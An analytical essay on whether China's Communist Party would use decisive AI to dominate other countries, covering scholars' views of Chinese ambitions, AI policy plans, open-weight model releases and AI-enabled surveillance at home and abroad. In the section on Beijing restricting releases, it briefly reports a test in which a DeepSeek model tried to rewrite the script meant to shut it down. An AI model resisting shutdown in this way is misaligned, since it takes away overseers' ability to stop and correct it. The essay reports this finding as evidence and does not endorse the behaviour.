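Many international relations theorists expect states to want more as they grow more powerful. Kang and colleagues regard China as a counterexample. Its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, yet its main claims are older than the People's Republic. A Qing negotiator insisted in 1895 that Taiwan could not be given away, and Mao Zedong said much the same in 1958.

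A state can enforce its claims much harder without changing them. China's dashed line around most of the South China Sea dates from a map published in 1948 by the government the Communists overthrew. The Communists even removed two of the dashes. But China built its large military outposts on reefs there only in the 2010s, once it had the dredgers and the navy to do so. The arrival of the Chinese coast guard matters more to a Filipino fishing crew than the age of the claim.

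China has also tried to influence more things as its power has grown, as the Panama dispute shows. The dispute is weak evidence that China wants hegemony, since any large trading country would care about the canal. But it suggests that the Party's idea of its own security expands with its reach.

According to Doshi, Chinese leaders show greater ambitions when they think America is weakening. They may have held those ambitions all along or acquired them as the chance arose, but other countries would face more demands either way. The late Singaporean leader Lee Kuan Yew, who knew many of China's leaders, thought it obvious that they aspired to be number one in Asia and eventually the world. He also said China might be willing to share the century with the United States as an equal.

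Some Chinese experts think China's ambitions are more modest. Da Wei of Tsinghua University, whom Kuo quotes, doubts that China is eager to replace the United States as the leading country and doesn't think it has the capability. Decisive AI would give China that capability, and it's hard to tell how much of the reluctance would remain. *China rises in an unstable world* (von Sydow, 2026) reviews forecasts by Chinese scholars, who widely predict that China will expand its influence and lead in technology, but expecting more power doesn't mean China has decided how to use it.

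Scobell and He warn against filling that gap by assuming the worst. They think American analysts infer maximum ambitions from Chinese capabilities, just as Chinese leaders infer hostile intentions from America's armed forces and alliances. Each side then arms against what it fears, which the other takes as confirmation of its own fears. The warning is sound for present policy, but it is a weaker guide to how the Party would act with decisive AI, because everything known about the Party's conduct comes from a period in which other powers could resist it.

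### What a Party with decisive AI might do

None of these scholars was writing about decisive AI, but their positions have different implications for it.

If Doshi is right, the Party would move quickly. In his theory, China becomes bolder whenever its leaders see American power decline, and decisive AI would cause the largest decline they had seen. They would take Taiwan, push American forces out of Asia and break up American alliances. They might also go well beyond the partial hegemony he describes, because that is a goal for a country that still has to work around a strong United States.

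If China's aims are limited, the Party would settle its disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea on its own terms and then seek little more. Governments elsewhere could expect punishment for challenging the Party over Taiwan, Tibet or Xinjiang, but they would otherwise run their own affairs. New territorial claims, or orders to distant countries about matters unrelated to China, would be strong evidence that its aims are not limited.

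If fear drives the Party's expansion abroad, the Party might ease off once it felt safe. But decisive AI would make it safe only until someone else built the same thing. The surest protection would be to stop every other country from doing so, which would mean inspecting or controlling their datacenters and chip factories, and forcing the United States to accept these limits. That would be global dominance, even if the only motive were survival. Whether the Party chose restraint or domination would depend on how long it expected its safety to last. Scobell and He judge that its leaders are confident about the near future and much more worried about the decades after that, which makes domination easier to imagine.

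## What do China's AI policy and open-weight releases show about the state's intentions?

A government that wanted decisive AI would try to build it first and then guard it closely. China's published plans contain very little about superhuman AI, and Chinese companies openly release the weights of many of their strongest models. Both facts are evidence against a Chinese bid for decisive AI today. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, because plans can change quickly and Beijing began considering limits on such releases in 2026.

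### What the plans ask for

The leading American AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental work. Many people in the industry expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to follow. If China's leaders wanted to build these systems first, their main statements on AI since 2025 should contain some sign of it.

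| Statement | Applications | Self-reliance | Control | The frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | AI in old and new industries and in science | High-end chips and basic software | New laws, risk monitoring and emergency response | "Win superiority" in AI through advances in theory and methods |
| AI+ plan, August 2025 | 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, 90 percent by 2030 | AI chips and very large computing clusters | Security reviews; AI for policing and managing the internet | Research on several kinds of model; no mention of AGI |
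| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | AI throughout the economy, with help for displaced workers | "Extraordinary measures" to replace foreign technology | Registration of algorithms and checks throughout a system's life | "Explore development paths" for general AI |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | AI for "all sectors and businesses" | Criticism of countries that overuse national security as an argument | AI "always under human control" | AI should not be one country's "solo performance" |

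The phrase "win superiority" is the best evidence in the table for a race. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the state news agency's summary of the session, attributes it to Xi, who also told his colleagues to face the areas where China was behind. The state-run China Daily printed Cao's *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (2025) under a subheading about gaining a "first-mover advantage".

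In *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, specialists drew different conclusions from the same summary of a Politburo session on AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought China's leaders saw falling behind as an existential threat, and summed up their attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that Xi did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even the large language models behind ChatGPT, and that the expert who lectured the Politburo was an older specialist in computer vision. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute took a position between the two, that officials would tacitly support AGI if it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms.

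Xi clearly wants China to be ahead in AI, but the summary is mostly about chips, industry, education and regulation. Being ahead in those areas could mean having the world's most automated factories rather than its most intelligent model.

Adoption is even more prominent in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or the AI+ plan. Its targets cover farms, hospitals, schools and elder care, and China could meet them with models several months behind the frontier. Parts of the plan would also help frontier developers, especially its support for very large computing clusters. The State Council also wants officials to get better at using AI for "maintaining and shaping national security", which in China includes the Party's hold on power. Xi returned to the subject in November 2025 at another study session, this one on control of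 the internet. The American translators of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) concluded that he sees AI as more of a help than a threat to that control. The plans therefore show a much clearer interest in regime security than in superintelligence.

Only the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030, seems to mention AGI by name. In Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer calls this the first explicit reference in a major national policy document. She thinks the word "explore" shows that Beijing is not yet convinced that today's methods are the only route to more general AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, counted 30 mentions of AI in the plan. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), adds that the drafters want industry-specific models developed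 alongside general ones.

Even the reference to AGI is doubtful, because the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", software that handles many kinds of task. A reader pointed this out in reply to the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, and added that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. The post takes the term to mean AGI, but treats the mention, half a sentence in a 140-page document, as a sign that the drafters had not grasped how important the technology was. Neither interpretation suggests a crash program to build AGI.

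Analysts also disagree about the plan's general tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models in one index. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and puts broad use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Arcesati objects in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, and that planners are betting heavily on it. But much of that bet is on robots and other machines, so her point is compatible with a focus on applications.

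In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, delivered at the World AI Conference in July, Xi (2026) compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which any country kept to itself. But he was addressing foreign guests, and he also offered them 5,000 training places for developing countries and a new international AI organization based in Shanghai. He had good reason to sound generous, so China's domestic plans are better evidence of what the state is doing.

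### Is China in a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that most of their influential advisers doubted it was close. They also saw no sign of a Chinese state program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

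American AI companies' use of China to seek government support is well documented. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies have since cited China when lobbying for military contracts, faster datacenter construction and weaker regulation. The article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it elaborates his thesis and does not independently confirm it.

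People with a financial interest in claiming that China is racing to build AGI can still be right. The skeptics' best evidence against the claim concerns money and chips. Transformer found no concerted government effort to centralize the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

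Beijing's chip policy also fits poorly with a sprint to be first in AI. In April, USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), published by the congressional commission on China, reported that Chinese leaders were pressing developers to use domestic hardware. A government that cared above all about being first would want its developers to use the best chips available, from any country. The pressure makes more sense if the government expects a long contest and fears that Washington will cut off its chip supply.

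Other evidence suggests that the state backs frontier AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI by the state-owned Bank of China, official warnings to AI leaders about traveling abroad, and the head of Alibaba making AGI his company's main goal. The government demands "decisive breakthroughs" in chips in the Five-Year Plan, and Trivium China expects subsidies, cheap credit and government orders to follow. The state may also open its enormous stores of data to companies that train models.

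Most of this support would be useful whether or not Beijing wanted superhuman AI. A company can use the same chip to train a frontier model or to inspect car parts, and the public record doesn't show which use officials have in mind. The absence of a Chinese Manhattan Project offers limited reassurance, because the United States doesn't have one either. American companies reached the frontier mainly with private money and in pursuit of their own goals. Chinese companies could do the same while the government publicly emphasized applications such as farm machinery, and the Party could take an interest in superhuman AI after a company had built it.

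The skeptics' evidence is also becoming dated. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how well an AI model could break into computer systems. By July 2026, Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against them, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Zhou Hongyi, the founder of a large Chinese cybersecurity company, said that China needed its own Mythos. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, still judged that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it were racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They warned that China might feel compelled to start racing if Americans kept insisting that a race was under way.

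Beijing could be running a secret program, but a large one would be difficult to hide. It would need many advanced chips, which China is short of, so the state would probably have to take them from companies that already have too few. The most reasonable conclusion is that China's government wants to lead the world in AI and is paying for much of what a frontier effort would need, but has not made superhuman AI a goal in itself.

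### The models China gives away

Open-weight releases provide a different kind of evidence, because they are actions with real costs. Four Chinese developers matter most:

- **DeepSeek**, a company based in the eastern city of Hangzhou, surprised the world in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons through problems before answering. It has since released V4. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model for free.
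- **Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, which developers around the world have built into their products.
- **Moonshot AI** makes the Kimi models, including the very large Kimi K3.
- **Z.ai**, the current name of Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. GLM-5.2 attracted attention in Silicon Valley this summer for coming close to leading American models at a fraction of the price.

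The November report by two House committee chairmen lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using such models, according to the news site The Record. The chairmen accept that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, but they consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

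Adoption on this scale doesn't show why the companies released the models or why Beijing let them. Four explanations are common, and they lead to somewhat different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial catch-up | Companies close their best models once customers will pay for them | A company that has caught up keeps giving its best model away |
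| A state strategy to create dependence | Officials order or fund releases that tie foreign users to Chinese suppliers | Companies act first and officials approve afterward |
| Prestige | Leaders boast about the models abroad and protect their reputation | Beijing restricts popular models despite the embarrassment |
| Too little compute to serve users | Companies with the fewest chips release the most | Companies with plenty of chips release just as much |

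In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, finds some merit in all of these explanations. He thinks the attention DeepSeek received taught other start-ups that an open release could attract investors and skilled staff. An unknown company has trouble charging American prices, but it can win users by offering a free model while its American competitors keep even their older models closed. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all offer a mixture of open and closed models, as a business would if it wanted both publicity and revenue. In May, Anthropic observed that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models closed, which also fits this commercial explanation.

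A shortage of chips strengthens the commercial motive for releasing weights, because the users or foreign cloud companies that download them supply the compute. This probably matters most for start-ups such as Moonshot. The explanation is less convincing for Alibaba, which released Qwen even though it has a large cloud business. The new American limits on rented compute may test this explanation. If scarcity is the main motive, Chinese companies should keep releasing weights at least as freely as before, and become less willing only when they have more chips.

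Official documents support the view that open-weight releases are part of a state strategy. In the AI+ plan, the State Council calls for "internationally influential open-source projects" and suggests that universities give students credit for contributing to them. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a government plan translated by CSET, sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. But the order of events suggests that officials adopted a success they had not planned. Webster thinks DeepSeek's progress probably surprised many officials too. He also notes that the official phrase "open source and openness" dates to 2017, before modern language models existed.

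Open weights are also an odd tool for creating dependence. If Beijing banned further releases, every copy already downloaded would keep working. Foreign companies would lose access to future versions and might have to pay for an American model instead, which would be expensive for some. But this would give Beijing less leverage than control over a service it could switch off. How far such leverage could become political power depends on the whole range of Chinese technology used abroad, of which models are only one part.

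Prestige helps explain the government's attitude to open-weight releases better than it explains the companies'. In March, Premier Li Qiang boasted that Chinese models led the world's open-source ecosystem, and in July Xi called on all countries to "encourage open source". Companies seem to release weights mainly to find customers and save compute, while the state allows it because China gains influence and admiration and gives up little.

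### Political content in the weights

Chinese models also carry the Party's censorship abroad. China regulates in unusual detail what AI services may say about politics, and Webster notes that developers build some of these restrictions into the weights before release. A student in Nairobi who runs a Chinese model on a laptop may therefore get an evasive answer about the Tiananmen Square killings, even with no Chinese official monitoring the conversation. In a 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek models repeated misleading Party narratives about four times as often as the American models tested.

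The censorship in Chinese models could shape foreign opinion if those models became the usual source of answers in many countries, but it is poor evidence that anyone released them for that purpose. The companies have to satisfy censors at home, and a single model for all markets is cheaper than two. Someone planning a foreign propaganda campaign would also be unwise to publish the weights, since users can retrain the models to answer more freely. A hosted service would give far more control, because the operator could change the answers at any time and see who was asking.

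### Beijing considers closing the door

In 2026 the government started to treat advanced models as assets to protect. In April the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system for open models. Basic models would only need to be registered, more advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay unpublished or inside China.

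The Ministry of Commerce then met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. According to The Straits Times, officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as crimes against national security. They had not decided whether or when to impose limits, which might apply only to future models. Analysts quoted the same day in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that regulation could change soon.

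Nine days later in Shanghai, Xi praised open source, and his next point was that AI must be secure and controllable. Some observers took the praise as a decision to keep allowing open-weight releases, but Webster thinks the government had not decided how to balance openness with security and control. The government could stop the releases, so allowing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 showed that it did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

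Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this. People in China must prove their identity to use the platforms that reach a mass audience, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely to change it. A joint American and British assessment found that the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models still lagged significantly, which may be one reason officials have waited.

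By October the government had proposed export controls on AI. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), interpreted the proposal as a reminder that Beijing could cut off the supply, not as a decision to do so.

Companies are becoming more cautious as well. On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy under which it will approve the release of a model's weights separately from the model's use on DeepSeek's own servers. The two decisions might differ because people who download the weights run the model without the provider's safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) mentions a test that Concordia AI had reported about a week before the policy. In 40 percent of trials without those safeguards, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down, compared with 12 percent of trials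 with them.

A move toward closed models would therefore be hard to interpret. Beijing might restrict releases to prevent accidents and crime, to help its companies earn more, or to keep a military advantage. Washington also restricted access in June, when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic temporarily shut them off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. Few people outside China took the ban as proof that the United States sought global dominance.

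### Why open weights fit badly with a monopoly

A country would need a large lead in AI to dominate others with it, and China loses any lead a model gives it once a Chinese company publishes the weights. American companies can download the model, study how it works and use it to improve their own. They also have much more compute, so they could run more copies of the model than its developer could. If the model were good enough to speed up AI research, China would be giving that help to the competitors best equipped to use it, and it could not withdraw the weights later.

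No government that thought its companies' current models were close to providing decisive power, and wanted to keep that power for itself, would let those companies release them openly. The releases are therefore good evidence that Beijing either doesn't see today's models that way or isn't seeking a monopoly, but they don't show which. A government could give away models that trail the frontier to gain customers and goodwill, and still intend to keep the first one that pulled ahead.

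Under its new policy, DeepSeek will compare a model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models before releasing the new model's weights. A model well ahead of both would face the closest scrutiny, and only that kind of model could be decisive in achieving global dominance. No Chinese company is known to have built such a model, so nobody has yet seen what Beijing would do with one.

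If Beijing let a company publish a model that was clearly the best in the world, it would be very hard to argue that the Party wanted to hold decisive AI alone. Keeping the model closed would be much weaker evidence that it did, since American companies do the same with their best models. It would be more worrying if the state also denied the model to most Chinese companies, took over its development and gathered the country's scarce chips to improve it.

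## Does China's surveillance record at home predict how it would use AI abroad?

China's party-state has used AI to watch its own citizens for about a decade, most harshly in the western region of Xinjiang. Amodei and Anthropic treat that record as a warning to other countries. The record is good evidence of how the Party treats people it already governs, and it gives exiles and foreign critics of Beijing some idea of what to expect. It is much weaker evidence that the Party would try to govern other countries.

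### Surveillance in Xinjiang

About 12 million Uyghurs live in China, most of them in Xinjiang. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how the authorities covered the region with facial-recognition cameras and forced residents to install surveillance apps on their phones. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that officials were also collecting DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, partly during free medical checkups.

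Software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined records from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and flagged people whose behavior looked suspicious. Officers investigated them and entered the findings in an app. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app in 2019 and found that it singled out 36 types of people. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and rarely socializing with neighbors. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps that they called education and training centers, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

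The software did not have to be accurate to do this. Early versions wrongly classified some people as high-risk, but police had orders to follow the results without question. But the system needed large numbers of police to staff the checkpoints, officials to visit homes and guards to run the camps. AI picked out targets for a coercive apparatus that already controlled the territory, and China has nothing like that apparatus in other countries.

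Similar methods later spread to the rest of China. In late 2022, people in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. Police traced even some protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, then visited them at home to warn them.

### What language models have added

Facial recognition can identify a person, but police also need to combine the identification with other records quickly enough to act. Chinese officials hope language models will help. Ryan and colleagues looked for evidence in procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and state media.

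| Area | Example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Police in Weiyuan County, in Gansu province, use DeepSeek to analyze suspects' movements and vehicles | Officers decide whom to stop and make the arrests |
| Prosecution | Models trained on more than 200,000 legal documents recommend sentences in Shanghai | Prosecutors decide, but must justify some departures from the model's advice |
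| Courts | A system in Shenzhen drafts judgments in civil and commercial cases | Judges confirm the key facts and the decision |
| Prisons | Fujian province uses DeepSeek to profile inmates from their communications, family background and risk assessments | Staff manage the inmates |
| Censorship | Software from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance finds and deletes banned posts within seconds | Reviewers judge satire, coded language and new political sensitivities |
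| Minority languages | A state laboratory in Beijing builds models to monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean | Companies hire reviewers who can read Uyghur and Tibetan |

The rule for Shanghai's prosecutors is worrying because it makes leniency take extra work, in a country whose courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. If the model recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and complete an approval form. The same applies to a prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the model recommends prosecuting. Defense lawyers do not learn how the city's older case-handling software reaches its recommendations.

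Some of these abilities may exist only in advertisements. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and judge that city surveillance is still at an early stage of using language models. Censorship is more automated but still employs many people. A typical reviewer earns 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840) and helps train the software by correcting its mistakes. The Party still depends on human enforcers, but it is clearly paying for tools that reduce that dependence.

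### Two studies of facial recognition

It is hard to measure whether surveillance prevents unrest, because governments buy the most cameras where they expect trouble. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman partly addressed this problem in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They matched 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras.

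Researchers used the weather to estimate how facial recognition affected later protests, because weather influences whether people protest and officials can't control it. Weather that favored protests led to less unrest in areas that had invested heavily in facial recognition than elsewhere. Facial recognition companies also produced about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before it, including products for private customers. Repression and innovation could therefore reinforce each other.

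The result is suggestive, but areas that buy cameras may also be tightening policing in other ways. News reports also miss many protests, especially in a country that censors coverage of them.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists compiled 1,636 AI export deals with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 201 of the facial-recognition deals, and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no such pattern for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but may not have caused it, since a government that is already becoming more repressive has a reason to buy surveillance AI.

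Both studies predate the use of language models in policing. Later work describes in more detail how surveillance systems operate, though Ryan and colleagues do not estimate whether these systems reduce unrest. The 2022 protests suggest a partial effect. Years of installing cameras did not stop people from protesting, but the cameras made protesters much easier to find afterward.

### The argument from home to abroad

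People who expect China to use AI abroad as it does at home seldom spell out the steps. The argument needs something like these four claims:

1. The Party uses AI against people it considers threats, and Chinese law does not stop it.
2. It considers some people outside China to be threats.
3. Its tools would work on them.
4. With better AI, it would control foreign societies in much the same way as its own.

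China's record in Xinjiang is enough to establish the first claim. The second and third are true of certain people. The fourth doesn't follow from the others, because a government can harass its critics everywhere without wanting to run the countries they live in.

### Exiles and foreign critics

The best recent evidence about the Party's targets abroad comes from a ChatGPT account that OpenAI banned. OpenAI linked the account's user to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Party. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes more than 100 tactics from those reports. Operators filed false complaints to get dissidents' social media accounts suspended, and they spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. In one case they posed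 as US immigration officials to warn a critic who apparently lived in the United States.

The user claimed that 300 people did this work in one province, with equivalent teams in others. They reportedly ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor or stop them. The user may have exaggerated to impress superiors, and OpenAI competes with Chinese developers, which may bias its account. However, OpenAI's investigators found independent traces of several operations, including the fake obituary and a rare hashtag named in one report. The US Justice Department also charged 34 Chinese police officers in 2023 over a similar campaign against dissidents in the United States.

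The user targeted a foreign politician as well as exiles. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. The operation apparently went ahead without it, but it achieved very little. One of its videos appeared three times on a YouTube channel, and no copy had more than four views by late November. The user's unit also reported making over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received more than 300 shares or comments.

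Accounts that OpenAI banned earlier suggest an interest in surveillance as well as harassment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user who wanted help promoting a tool to scan X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for software that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Both asked only for documents about the tools, and OpenAI does not know whether anyone built them. It thinks these were individuals using ChatGPT on their own, not institutions adopting it.

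The laboratory building minority-language models has a more official plan to monitor opinion both in China's minority regions and in countries that have joined the Belt and Road Initiative. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and Mongolian and Kazakh are national languages in neighboring Mongolia and Kazakhstan. A model that can read Uyghur posts in Xinjiang can also read them in Istanbul, so this part of the surveillance system would be easy to use abroad.

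Together these cases are strong evidence that the Party will use AI against critics wherever they live. AI could matter even more abroad than at home, because it can translate and write fluently in foreign languages, and a provincial police bureau would struggle to hire people who can. But reading a person's posts does not give the Party the power to govern that person. The officers who impersonated American officials had no authority of their own in the United States, while police in Xinjiang could go to people's homes.

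### Autocracy is not aggression

Critics of Amodei's argument object that autocracy describes how a state treats its own people, not how it treats other countries. Francisco Franco's Spain was repressive for decades without trying to conquer Europe, and the United States was a democracy when it invaded Iraq in 2003. A country's record of wars and threats should therefore count for more than its repression at home in predicting whether it would use AI to dominate others. Amodei himself writes that the people most likely to suffer from the Party's AI-enabled repression are Chinese.

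Those who think China's record at home predicts how it would use AI abroad can answer that the Party doesn't separate domestic security from foreign affairs. It treats an exile's speech, or a Japanese politician's remark about Inner Mongolia, as a matter of its own security. They can add that a leader who has silenced critics at home faces less resistance to a reckless policy abroad, because no opposition party or free press can expose the harm it does.

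The reply shows that domestic repression removes some obstacles to aggression and spills across borders, but not that the Party wants to rule foreigners. Evidence for that motive has to come from the Party's wider aims, and scholars disagree about those.

Chinese AI can also hurt people abroad when its users have no political aim. Ryan and colleagues report that more than 600 Chinese fishing boats have used one AI platform to locate fish by satellite. Some work off Mauritania, where local fishers blame Chinese fleets for shrinking catches. State subsidies help pay for those fleets, but the fleets fish for profit, and their fishing doesn't give China control of Mauritania's government.

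### Do buyers ask for these systems?

Some writers see surveillance exports and police cooperation as ways for Beijing to spread its form of government. Wong and Kenley (2026) say in *Dark Path*, a study of Chinese projects in El Salvador, that China sends police advisers, training and AI surveillance equipment to partner countries to export its own security model. Their evidence for this is thin, because most of the projects they examine in detail involve things like school laptops, and they infer the surveillance risk largely from Chinese law.

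In *The Beijing Effect*, Erie and Streinz reject the idea that China simply exports its values and system of government along with its technology. They attribute its influence to both "push" from China and "pull" from the countries that buy. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that is much more critical of Beijing, also describes a pull. Many undemocratic governments want the internet for economic growth but fear that it will help dissidents organize, and China offers a way to get the growth without that risk.

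Democracies want some of the same tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared Xinjiang's policing platform with five other systems:

- license plate readers in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- software that checks welfare applications in the Netherlands
- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to select targets
- Sfera, a facial-recognition system in Russia

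They found that, under both kinds of government, agencies reused administrative data for policing, rules failed to deter misuse, and the staff who were supposed to check the software often did not.

Defenders reply that similar designs can have very different consequences. Amsterdam dropped its welfare software after a pilot showed that it was biased, while police in Xinjiang had to follow a system known to make errors. The comparison gives this reply some support, because it matches the systems by features and not by scale or harm. None of the democratic systems sent more than 15,000 people to camps in a week, as the one in Xinjiang did.

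Defenders can argue that demand for surveillance exports doesn't excuse the seller. A government facing protests may want to identify the protesters, but it can do so sooner if a Chinese company offers a finished system with training. Beijing also tries to increase demand. According to Global Voices' *How China’s model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia* (2025), researchers at the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 expect Chinese-style controls to spread because China signs technology agreements while promoting its own rules as best practice. That is a forecast, but it fits the pattern in the export study. The buyers still choose when to use the equipment and against whom, so supplying it doesn't make China their ruler.

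### Does infrastructure carry values with it?

A related fear is that Chinese technology will make other societies more authoritarian even if their governments don't intend it. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) tested a version of this fear about the internet. In 2019 Huawei proposed New IP, a replacement for the basic rules computers use to exchange data. Western newspapers reported that it would build tracking and a "shut up command" into the network. Other governments blocked the proposal at the United Nations telecommunications agency.

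Alex Mueller and Christopher Yoo doubt that New IP's purpose was repression. China already controls its internet through company licenses, state-run gateways, real-name registration and rules that make platforms responsible for what users post. None of these requires a new protocol. Companies and countries could have ignored New IP even if the agency had approved it. Huawei had a commercial motive, because New IP promised fast, reliable connections, which China's industrial policy was promoting and Huawei hoped to sell. Mueller and Yoo accept that some of New IP's security features raised legitimate concerns.

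Mueller and Yoo also argue more broadly against expecting technology to determine politics. American leaders once believed that the internet would bring democracy wherever it went, but it failed to do so in China, Russia and Iran. Mueller and Yoo think the opposite belief, that Chinese infrastructure will bring repression, is the same mistake. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies this argument to AI in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, where he calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world.

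Defenders can reasonably reply that a facial-recognition system for police is much less neutral than a protocol, because its buyers want it to identify people. They can also reply that Chinese language models differ from a protocol in having built-in censorship, although the American company Perplexity has offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove that censorship.

Mueller and Yoo doubt that Chinese infrastructure would increase repression among governments that have not "already embraced authoritarianism". But better tools may determine whether repression succeeds under governments that have embraced it, or in weak democracies whose leaders are tempted to.

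### Entrenchment, assistance and foreign rule

The record supports three different predictions to very different degrees, and writers who warn of AI-enabled authoritarianism often run them together.

The Party would almost certainly use advanced AI to entrench itself at home, because it is already trying to. It is uncertain how well the tools will work and how many people the Party will still need to run them.

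China would probably also help other autocrats stay in power. Its companies already sell them surveillance technology, and the Party benefits when fewer democratic governments are around to criticize it. Better and cheaper AI would let a poor autocracy buy monitoring that now requires a large, skilled police force. If this happened in dozens of countries, it would be a disaster for freedom, even if each ruler remained independent of Beijing and some quarreled with it.

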